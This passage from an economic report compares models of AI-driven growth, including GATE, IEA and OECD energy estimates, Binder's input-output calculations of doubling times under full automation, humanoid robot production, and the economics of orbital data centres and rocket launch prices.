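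GATE's figures need heavy qualification. At the default settings, 20% of world output immediately goes to developing AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 35 times the capital spending that leading cloud companies plan for 2026. A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions in GATE and knows in advance that full automation will succeed, unless users switch on an option for uncertainty. Real investors lack that certainty, and competitors may capture much of the benefit from their research.

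GATE also doesn't distinguish physical work from other work. Its AI workers can do any task without robots, so the model leaves out the equipment they would need to lay cables or assemble turbines. It therefore overstates the speed of automation and understates the demand for machines. The model is biased in the other direction by holding general technology constant, which leaves out inventions that AI might make outside computing. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise forecasts. The results are more useful for studying the order in which investment happens.

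### The IEA's estimate of extra energy demand

Spencer and Singh's report for the IEA estimates how much AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand in 2035, compared with a future without this growth. The summary gives an increase of 1% to 4%, but the detailed chapter gives 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. That range runs from about the United Kingdom's annual energy use to about Japan's. The summary's figures may be rounded from the estimated effect on GDP, which is 1.3% to 3.8%, rather than the effect on energy.

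The GDP figures come from Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a study by economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Harvard. They first estimate the productivity gain in each industry over ten years:

gain = 30% × share of tasks AI can help with × increase in the share of firms using AI

In experiments, workers using AI were on average 30% more productive. AI can help with about 48% of tasks in finance, so a 40-percentage-point rise in adoption would increase productivity there by about 5.8%. The central scenario assumes that AI spreads as quickly as computers and the internet did. Filippucci and colleagues then put the industry gains into a model of trade between 76 countries, because cheaper services in one country can benefit customers in another. In the model, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage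 points, depending on the country.

The IEA entered the additional GDP into its energy models for each major economy. Energy demand rises by only about 0.7% for each 1% of extra GDP, mainly because AI benefits finance, software and other services that use little energy. The richest countries also gain the most, and their energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has risen by a quarter.

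These estimates are separate from data centres' own electricity use, which the IEA expects to reach 700 to 1,700 TWh (2.5 to 6 exajoules) in 2035. The *World Energy Outlook* includes data centres in its scenarios but leaves out the growth effect, which the IEA considers too uncertain. It also leaves out the savings of up to 14 exajoules that companies might achieve by using AI to run factories, buildings and transport more efficiently. Investors can't simply add the three figures together, because some are much more uncertain than others.

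The estimate excludes full automation because of choices made at its first step. Filippucci and colleagues measure which tasks language models available in 2023 could speed up by at least half, with or without additional software. They treat human-level AI as a separate case with faster, accelerating growth, and cite OECD work from 2025 that described AI as far from that level. They also exclude robots because they consider near-term progress in robotics too uncertain. These choices were reasonable for a study of AI as a tool, but the 2023 models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

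Updating the inputs would not turn this into a model of human-level AI. Even if every firm adopted AI and it could help with 60% of tasks, the highest share in any country studied, the formula would give a one-time productivity gain of 18%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI workers could build more chips and robots that add to the workforce.

### Comparison with an earlier energy estimate

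*Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) estimated that AI adoption would increase US energy use by 28 petajoules a year, or about 0.03%. Meeting this demand would take about 0.9 gigawatts of new generating capacity each year. Google funded the work but had no role in the analysis.

The study combined expert ratings of how much AI could help with 19,265 tasks into scores for 55 industries. It then applied Acemoglu's figures for profitable use (23%) and cost savings (27%), and multiplied each industry's extra output by its energy use per dollar in 2014. Almost half of the total, 12.5 petajoules, comes from education. The data imply that education used nearly 6% of the country's energy, which seems far too high for schools and universities, so with accurate data this method may give an even smaller total.

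The same increase every year for a decade would total about 0.3%, a third of the IEA's lowest estimate. The studies cover different areas, but the IEA's result is also larger because the OECD expects AI to help more and spread further. Both estimates assume that the economy will keep roughly the same structure. In Harding and Moreno-Cruz's formula, even free AI labour for every suitable task would add only about 450 petajoules, or half a per cent of US energy use. The ceiling is this low because the formula leaves out the possibility that cheap labour would let the country build many more factories.

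### Which forecast calls for which model

The accelerator principle allows a comparison of these models by the orders they imply for long-lasting equipment. The table assumes that physical capital grows as fast as output and that a thirtieth of it wears out each year. With normal growth of 3%, yearly orders are 6.3% of the existing stock. Where a model gives only the extra growth from AI, the table adds it to the normal 3%.

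| Model | Growth a year | Orders compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | up to 3.1% | up to 2% higher |
| Filippucci and colleagues, central scenario | 3.1% to 3.95% | 2% to 15% higher |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario in 2040 | 13% | 2.6 times |
| Korinek and Suh, human-level AI | 18% | 3.4 times |
| GATE, during automation | 6% to 60% | 1.5 to 10 times |

The estimates for the first two models are probably too high for heavy assets, because most of the growth is in services. The GATE estimate is too high for conventional equipment early in the boom, when much of the investment goes to computing. Any of the faster rates would also require manufacturers to expand far more quickly than turbine makers now plan to.

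Acemoglu's or the OECD's model, with newer figures for what AI can do, suits an investor who expects AI to remain an assistant. If AI takes over more and more office work but important jobs still need people, Jones and Tonetti's model is a better choice. If AI reaches human level without capable robots, the investor can treat physical work as the bottleneck. Demand for equipment could then rise even before output does, because office workers who move into construction or manufacturing need tools and machines. If capable robots also arrive, the investor can start with Korinek and Suh's model of full automation. Restrepo's model and GATE are useful for estimating how much of the growth depends on computing.

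The choice of model affects even cautious forecasts. The research organisation RAND compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. GDP grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in the Agent World. RAND regards this figure as an upper bound on the benefit. It is four times the largest gain in the OECD's central scenario but far below the top of GATE's range.

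A common mistake is to forecast human-level AI but take its effect on energy demand from a model of modest AI. Suppose an investor expects human-level AI and robots in 2030 but uses the IEA's upper estimate of 2.6% more energy in 2035. If the economy grew at 18% a year for those five years, it would be almost twice as large in 2035 as it would have been at 3%. Even at the IEA's ratio of 0.7% more energy for each 1% of GDP, energy demand would be about 60% above the baseline. The ratio would probably be higher in an economy that was building robots and steelworks instead of selling software, although shortages of power plants might keep energy use below demand.

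The opposite mistake is to justify a turbine factory with growth rates from GATE while expecting AI to remain a tool. Averaging the models can also mislead. An investor who gives a 30% chance to the 60% increase and a 70% chance to a 2% increase gets an average of about 19%, which neither model predicts. A factory built for 19% would have too few customers if the increase were 2% and a long queue if it were 60%, so the investor needs to value the factory separately in each case.

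All of these models treat physical capital as one quantity, or as two if they separate out computing. They can't show whether an economy growing by 18% a year would run short of electrical transformers before it ran short of steel. Answering that question requires a model that tracks what each industry buys from the others.

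## Estimating growth in factories and power once machines can do all the work

The economist Wassily Leontief developed a model of this kind in the 1930s. His input-output tables have a row and a column for every industry, and each entry gives the amount that one industry buys from another, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. According to Binder, Leontief projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could switch to making weapons. The US government still surveys businesses every five years to make new tables, and it publishes companion tables of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

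In an economy that doesn't trade with others, everything an industry makes has one of four uses:

output = inputs used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption

Only new equipment makes the economy larger. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest possible growth, which happens when people consume nothing and every industry expands at the same rate. No real economy would do this, but the calculation shows how much the production process limits growth once workers are no longer scarce.

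### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and energy, and AI does all the work for free.

| | Machine factories | Power stations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $100 of machines | $25 of energy |
| Energy used up | $25 | none |
| Machines owned | $100 | $100 |
| Machines that wear out each year | $10 | $10 |

The factories use all the energy and make $100 of machines a year. Of these, $20 replace worn-out machines, which leaves $80 to add to a stock of $200. The economy therefore grows by 40% a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives different rates:

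| Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Households take $40 of the machines | 20% |
| Factories also need $10 of robots and chips | 38% |
| Those robots and chips cost ten times as much | 23% |
| Power stations need twice as many machines | 23% |
| Power stations have $130 of the machines and factories only $70 | 25% |

In the last case, the economy owns as much equipment as before, but too much of it is in power stations, so the factories can make only $70 of machines and some of the energy goes unused. Growth speeds up again once enough new machines have gone to the factories to restore the balance. A modern economy would have to make a similar adjustment on a much larger scale, because most of its equipment serves consumers.

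With hundreds of industries, economists write the outputs as a list, x, and solve:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

For each dollar of an industry's output, A lists the inputs it uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment it needs to own. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which the two sides are equal for some mix of industries that all have positive output.

### Growth with 2017 production methods

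In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 US industries, using 2017 tables. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but that each industry otherwise keeps its old methods. A robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works nonstop, replaces about four people. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, and does the thinking of about 130 people. The figure of 130 follows from an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100.

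The table gives the time the economy would take to double, depending on how intensively it used its equipment.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Robots and chips at expected cost | Robots and chips at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 years | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Staffed round the clock | 0.81 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
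| No stops, even for maintenance | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time by about three-quarters, a larger effect than Binder's later article suggests. Costs will probably be higher than Binder's at first. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone for a present-day humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Still, the doubling time in the table's slowest case is about two years, compared with more than 23 years for an economy growing at 3% a year.

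Binder then adds some factors that the basic calculation leaves out. For equipment that runs round the clock, assuming that mining needs twice as much capital raises the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.0. Assuming that new equipment takes an average of one month to become productive, and buildings six months, raises it to 1.2 years. If people also consume a little under half of the output, the economy takes 2.2 years to double. Tables for other rich countries give similar maximum rates, but Binder could not find reliable ones for China.

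Assuming 2017 methods also makes the estimated growth too slow in some respects. Mining companies would no longer need offices for managers or cabs in their trucks. Manufacturers could return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed less equipment for each tonne of steel, which would help once labour was cheap. The maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from historical US tables has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machines. Binder combines such changes to reach a central estimate of a four-to-eight-month doubling time. This is less certain than the one-year figure, because nobody has run a modern factory on a mixture of methods from different decades.

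### Why efficient AI would not reduce this demand

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make very different things from today's economy. The table gives each industry's share of total output at 2017 prices. Prices would change a great deal during such a boom, so the shares are only a rough guide.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
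| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | close to zero | 1.4% |
| Data centres for AI workers | close to zero | 0.5% |

Construction, machinery and metals make up half of the output, and data centres only 0.5%. If AI workers needed no hardware and robots were free, the doubling time at round-the-clock use would fall from 0.88 years to 0.81, so the economy would need machinery and metals slightly sooner. AI that needs very little hardware could therefore still create enormous demand for machinery, metals and power, because cheap cognitive work removes the limit that labour supply sets on physical production.

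An electric steel mill that makes a million tonnes a year draws about 50 megawatts on average. If it employs 500 people, about 114 AI workers running around the clock could match their hours. Those AI workers would draw 160 kilowatts at 1,400 watts each, or just over 2 kilowatts at 20 watts each. Their robots, at about 1 kilowatt each, would draw another 114 kilowatts. Cutting each AI worker's power from 1,400 to 20 watts would therefore reduce the mill's power needs by only about a third of one per cent, while building a second mill would double them.

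### How long the change would take

The economy would need time to move from making consumer goods and services to making machines. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows each year by:

increase in capital = g × automated sector's capital + s × existing economy's output

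Here g is the automated sector's own growth rate and s is the share of existing output that investors put in. If the existing economy stays the same size, total output doubles when the automated sector has caught up with it. This takes t years:

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ s)

The letter k stands for the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, which is about $3 in the United States. The country spends about 13% of its output on buildings, equipment and other physical capital, so s could hardly be higher than that at first. With g at 0.6 and s at 13%, the formula gives:

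t = (1 ÷ 0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 0.13) = 4.5 years

If investors put in only 0.1%, the answer is 12.5 years. Binder rounds the two results to about five and twelve.

| Share of output invested | Years to double if g = 0.6 | Years to double if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only eight years when g is 0.6, because growth compounds. One-thousandth of US output is roughly $30 billion a year, a small part of the $715 billion that leading cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. A few large companies could therefore start the process without waiting for the rest of the economy. After six years at that rate of investment, the automated sector would still produce only 2% as much as the existing economy, so investors would get little warning from national statistics.

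The simple model treats all equipment as alike. Binder's more detailed model follows 71 industries and calculates how a planner could best divide investment among them while people kept consuming as much as they do now. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small share of the economy. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, grow the slowest of the important industries.

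| Utilities' output | Normal use of equipment | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new equipment works as soon as someone orders it. The next table adds delays to the round-the-clock case and limits the share of the economy's output that goes into investment. Binder thinks a first doubling in about four to five years is most plausible.

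| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Both rows assume that investment takes a larger share of output than it does in the United States today, where it is about 18%. Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save at most a few months, because people still need most of them and little in a house, for example, would help to build a steelworks.

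Under the accelerator principle, equipment orders rise with the growth rate of output, so these doubling times can be used to estimate orders. If half of output is invested and the delay is half a year, utilities double in 4.3 years, growing about 17% a year. Yearly orders for their equipment, relative to the existing stock, would be about 3.3 times as large as in an economy growing at 3%. The second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. During that time, orders relative to the stock would be about six times normal, and the stock itself would already be larger.

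Manufacturers are nowhere near able to supply enough equipment to double US power capacity in 4.3 years. The United States has roughly 1,300 gigawatts of power plants, so doubling them would take about 300 gigawatts a year, more than four times what the world's gas turbine factories can make. Solar panels and batteries could provide some of that capacity. A model with 71 industries groups turbines with lathes and diggers, and transformers with household appliances, so it effectively assumes that a lathe factory can start making turbines. In the model, electricity holds back growth more than steel does, but the categories are too broad to estimate how much a shortage of transformers would delay the first doubling.

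### Fossil fuels, today's solar and minimal solar

The source of energy affects how fast an automated economy can grow. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. The table compares Binder's maximum growth rates for alternatives, assuming equipment runs round the clock and there are no construction delays.

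| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at 2017 costs | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar gives the slowest growth because panels need a lot of equipment and materials before they produce any power. The comparison also makes solar look better than it is, because it includes only four hours of batteries, which can't keep an economy running through the night. Still, a slower-growing economy would not necessarily buy less power equipment, because solar and nuclear plants need more capital goods per unit of energy than fossil fuels do.

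Binder studies the limits of solar power using energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce as much energy as its construction used. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that relied on such panels could not double its energy supply much faster than once a week, even if nothing else limited its growth. In the 2017 tables, today's solar panels have a payback time of about 1.6 years, including the energy used in their supply chain. Much of that energy goes into glass, frames and other parts that help a panel survive outdoors for 25 years.

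In an economy that doubles every few months, a solar panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's minimal design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, unrolls onto the ground and is held down by steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that work in films half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres. In about ten days, the whole system generates as much energy as it took to make. Adding the energy needed to build the factories, and the delays in building and running them, gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Versions with shorter cables or no batteries have doubling times between 9 and 23 days.

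Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to last a year. Supplying 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's present power use, would also take more iodine and caesium than current reserves hold. Binder thinks companies could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium.

Even with minimal solar power, the rest of the economy would take months to double, not weeks. In a version of Binder's model without offices and other equipment for human workers, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year, which means doubling in about seven months. Free energy would raise the rate to about 1.5 and shorten the doubling time to five and a half months, because the economy would then run short of machine tools and steel. If minimal solar works, machine makers could therefore keep growing for a long time.

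### AI-directed workers and the supply of robots

Binder's calculation begins when machines can already do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, for example by telling an inexperienced person how to repair a machine. They argue this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In their second stage, fully autonomous robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, which agrees with Binder's estimate. The last stage is nanotechnology, with tiny machines that build things very precisely.

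The tenfold gain matters if human-level AI arrives before capable robots, but it would require several large changes at once. About 21 million Americans work in manufacturing and construction. If another 42 million left office jobs to join them, the workforce would triple, and each person would still have to produce 3.3 times as much as today. Better instructions alone would probably not achieve that, because in a typical US manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range get only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. AI would also have to improve products and production methods. Unless it sharply reduced the equipment needed for each unit of output, tenfold production would take almost ten times as many machines, which factories could not supply in a few years.

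Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They doubt the trend is reliable, because most customers buy the robots for research or publicity.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that China alone shipped more than 30,000. Another Chinese industry group counted over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Different definitions may explain some of the gap. For example,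 the total of 18,000 humanoids made to date that Unitree announced in August excluded models on wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The estimate of just over 22,000 was almost four times the figure for a year earlier, which matches the six-month doubling time.

To estimate how fast production could grow if robots became really useful, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden increases in demand for other products. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They also estimated that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint,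 and two years or more in most Western countries.

The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely.

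Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use four years after full automation becomes possible. If production doubled every year and reached 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030, the total would pass 20 million in late 2031, which fits Binder's schedule if full automation becomes possible at the end of 2027. If production had reached only 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept doubling, the total would pass 20 million in early 2033. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, so these times could be shorter if robots helped to build other robots.

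The robots themselves would need little power. Twenty million of them at 1 kilowatt each would draw 20 gigawatts, about 4% of average US electricity use. Most of the extra power demand would come from the mines, smelters and factories where they worked.

### Chips, human tasks and raw materials

Some critics expect chip production to hold back an industrial boom. Advanced chips need extremely complex factories with long lead times, and more money may not speed them up much. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so even expensive chips would not slow it much, and that companies can make up for long lead times by starting more factories. But the tables measure how much chips cost, and an input that makes up a small share of costs can still delay everything else if nobody can make more of it. Binder accepts that broad industry categories could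 hide such a shortage. AI chip production has been doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which supports Binder's side.

A shortage of chips could limit the number of robots. If each robot needed one H100, 100 million robots would take about 60 times as much computing power as OpenAI has disclosed. If better algorithms cut the requirement seventyfold, the same robots would need 1.4 million H100s, which is less than OpenAI already has. More efficient AI could therefore increase demand for steel and power stations by allowing more robots to be built, which is the opposite of what the 20-watt puzzle suggests.

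Tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth, as in other models with bottleneck tasks. If people do one task in twenty, Binder's limit is a twentyfold increase in production, or a little over four doublings. At the speeds in the utilities table, production would reach that limit in roughly six to nine years. Many investments would pay for themselves before then.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, includes a more traditional objection, that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's figures partly support this, since oil would run short after about two doublings. Metals look less restrictive. Over the first several doublings, lower-grade ores might double or triple the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc, which would hardly change the growth rate. Manufacturers could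 also replace copper with aluminium in most cables. Thirtyfold growth is almost five doublings, so the objection applies more to the 2040s than to a power station ordered now. The paper also points out that rich countries find it hard to keep growing at 3%, but none of them has been able to manufacture its workforce.

### Regulation and missing customers

Governments could slow an automated economy by refusing permits or limiting the use of robots. Binder's model gives a rough idea of the effect of delay alone. If construction took about four years, tying up companies' money in unfinished buildings for an average of two years, the doubling time at round-the-clock use would rise from 0.88 to 1.4 years. Investors would lose a lot, but the economy would still grow far faster than any has before. An outright ban would slow growth much more.

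In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder says he expects bans to fail because some country would allow the factories and become much richer. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by investing all their output, but one invested only half, the other would produce more than twice as much after two years. The argument is persuasive for countries that fear each other's armies, but less so over the few years that decide whether a particular investment succeeds, because rich countries have restricted new housing and nuclear power for decades despite the cost.

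It is also unclear who would buy so much output. An economy that doubled every year would soon make far more cars than people could drive, and people who had lost their jobs might not be able to afford one. Binder answers that in the fastest-growing economy, producers sell mostly machines and materials to each other. Consumers also want more than they have now. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. If half of output went to consumers, the economy would still double every 20 months.

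People could use the output, but companies also need customers who can pay. A machine maker expands only if it expects other companies to keep ordering machines, and those companies will order only if they expect to sell something eventually. If most people's wages fell and governments did not share out the gains, the remaining buyers would be governments, the owners of the machines and anyone taking part in an arms race. These buyers might support very high output, but orders from a few of them could stop suddenly. The physical capacity to double is therefore a ceiling on demand, and actual orders could be much lower.

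### Possibility and likelihood

Vasco Grilo, who writes about AI and economics, makes a broader criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a post that shares the podcast. Grilo writes that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, and Binder's claim is conditional. Binder argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this prediction may be right.

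The growth rates are also the fastest the equipment could allow. Like GATE, Binder's transition model assumes a planner who knows in advance that automation will succeed. But the growth rates leave out new inventions, which would speed up economic growth.

Many experts expect much slower growth. In a survey from early 2026, they forecast that the US economy would grow by about 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. This forecast and Binder's estimate disagree less than they appear to, because surpassing people at many tasks could still leave bottlenecks that full automation would remove. An investor who expects AI to do most but not all physical work by 2035 can't assume a growth rate halfway between the two, because growth depends on which tasks still need people.

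## Estimating demand for rocket launches

Rockets have the smallest existing market of all the heavy assets that investors connect with AI, so a forecast that data centres will move into orbit implies much faster growth for launch companies than for makers of turbines or transformers.

### Who buys launches now

There were about 330 rocket launches in 2025, according to *SpaceX IPO Lifts Off* (2026), an investment blog's account of research by the bank Barclays. About 3,000 tonnes are launched worldwide each year, according to SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, as cited in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* by the venture capital firm Eka (2026). Together, these figures give an average of only about nine tonnes per launch.

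Most of the mass launched into orbit is broadband satellites. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's total each year since 2023, Fortune (2026) reports, and it uses most of that capacity for its own internet service, Starlink, which had 10.3 million subscribers and about 9,600 satellites in March 2026. This makes SpaceX both the largest seller and the largest buyer of launches, and it pays cost rather than the market price for its own. Amazon, which is building a rival network called Leo, has struggled to find enough rockets. The Vulcan rocket was meant to carry nearly half of Leo's satellites but went out of service after a failure in November 2026, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. Governments buy launches for military satellites, space-station crews and Moon missions. Scientific spacecraft are few and add little to the total mass.

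SpaceX designed Starship V3, the current version of its new rocket, to be fully reusable and carry 100 tonnes to orbit. Thirty full Starships could carry everything the world now launches in a year. Replacing old satellites adds some steady demand. Starlink satellites last about five years, so a fleet of 10,000 needs about 2,000 new ones a year. But SpaceX needs a new kind of cargo to fill the thousands of Starship flights it plans each year.

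### The case for computing in orbit

SpaceX expects that cargo to be orbital data centres, satellites that carry solar-powered AI chips. In a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, a satellite is in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The satellite also needs no grid connection or planning permission, and hardly any batteries.

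The disadvantages are also large. Everything has to go up on a rocket. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite needs large radiators. Radiation damages chips and corrupts data, and nobody can replace a broken part. The satellite lasts about five years, compared with decades for a building on Earth.

Several companies have started work anyway. The startup Starcloud launched a small test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and has applied to launch 88,000 satellites with about 20 gigawatts (GW) of computing in total. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600. A Chinese project has 12 satellites in orbit and has run one of Alibaba's AI models on them.

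### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June stock-market listing, gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first AI satellites. SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 GW of computing a year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year". Eka reads the prospectus as aiming for that rate by the late 2020s.

Elon Musk has since brought the start forward, saying in September that the first satellites would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and reach "significant scale" in 2028 (Insider Monkey, *Musk Moves Up SpaceX (SPCX)’s Orbital Data Center Timeline, Again*). The first model, AI1, will supply an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing, and SpaceX plans to build it at a new factory in Texas, according to Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. One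 such satellite could run about 85 AI workers at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 6,000 at 20 watts each. On December 1 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for these satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX also wants 5 to 10 GW of data centres on Earth by 2027, Griessel reports.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, approved the project on November 25. The licence covers up to a million satellites under the name Starmind and is the first the United States has granted for a constellation of data centres (David 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). At 120 kW each, a million satellites would supply 120 GW.

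The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build anything like that number. Canales points out that SpaceX did not have to post a bond and can meet its first deadline by launching one satellite by November 2033. Canales used to work at Viasat, which objected to the application. The FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. It accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, although nearly all of the planned satellites would fly higher. Amazon had asked the FCC to reject the application as "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to SpaceWar.

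All of this depends on Starship, which flew four times in 2026 through mid-November. It first reached orbit on September 28, when it released working Starlink satellites. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that the flight lasted nearly two orbits, less than SpaceX had planned, and that one engine on each stage shut down early. On the next flight, on November 13, the booster fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026). But the upper stage reached orbit, and a day later SpaceX caught it at the launch site for the first time (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*).

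The catch matters because the upper stage is harder to reuse than the booster. It returns at orbital speed, and its heat shield has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C without needing expensive repairs. SpaceX has flown a booster twice, but by the start of December it had not reflown an upper stage that had returned from orbit.

### Google's launch price threshold

Google announced a research plan called Project Suncatcher in November 2025. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of satellites carrying Google's own AI chips. In its example, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of the cluster's centre. Neighbouring satellites are 100 to 200 metres apart, so that laser links can carry data nearly as fast as cables in a data centre. Google plans to launch test satellites in early 2027 with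 Planet Labs, which makes imaging satellites.

Suncatcher's best-known number is a launch price of $200 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arrive at it by treating launch as a substitute for an electricity bill:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt ÷ years in orbit

At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like those in the second generation of Starlink is estimated to cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of power. Spread over five years, this implies a satellite mass of roughly 20 kilograms per kilowatt. US data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity, so at this price the launch costs about as much as the electricity it replaces. At $1,500 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $6,000 a year per kilowatt, more than any of them pay. The comparison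 leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so a launch price of $200 per kilogram makes orbital computing worth considering but is not enough to make it profitable. SatNews (2026) reports that the bank BNP Paribas puts the threshold higher, at about $300 per kilogram.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the price could fall to $200 by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched, and about 180 Starship launches a year would keep that trend going. With 70% fewer launches, the price would still fall to about $300.

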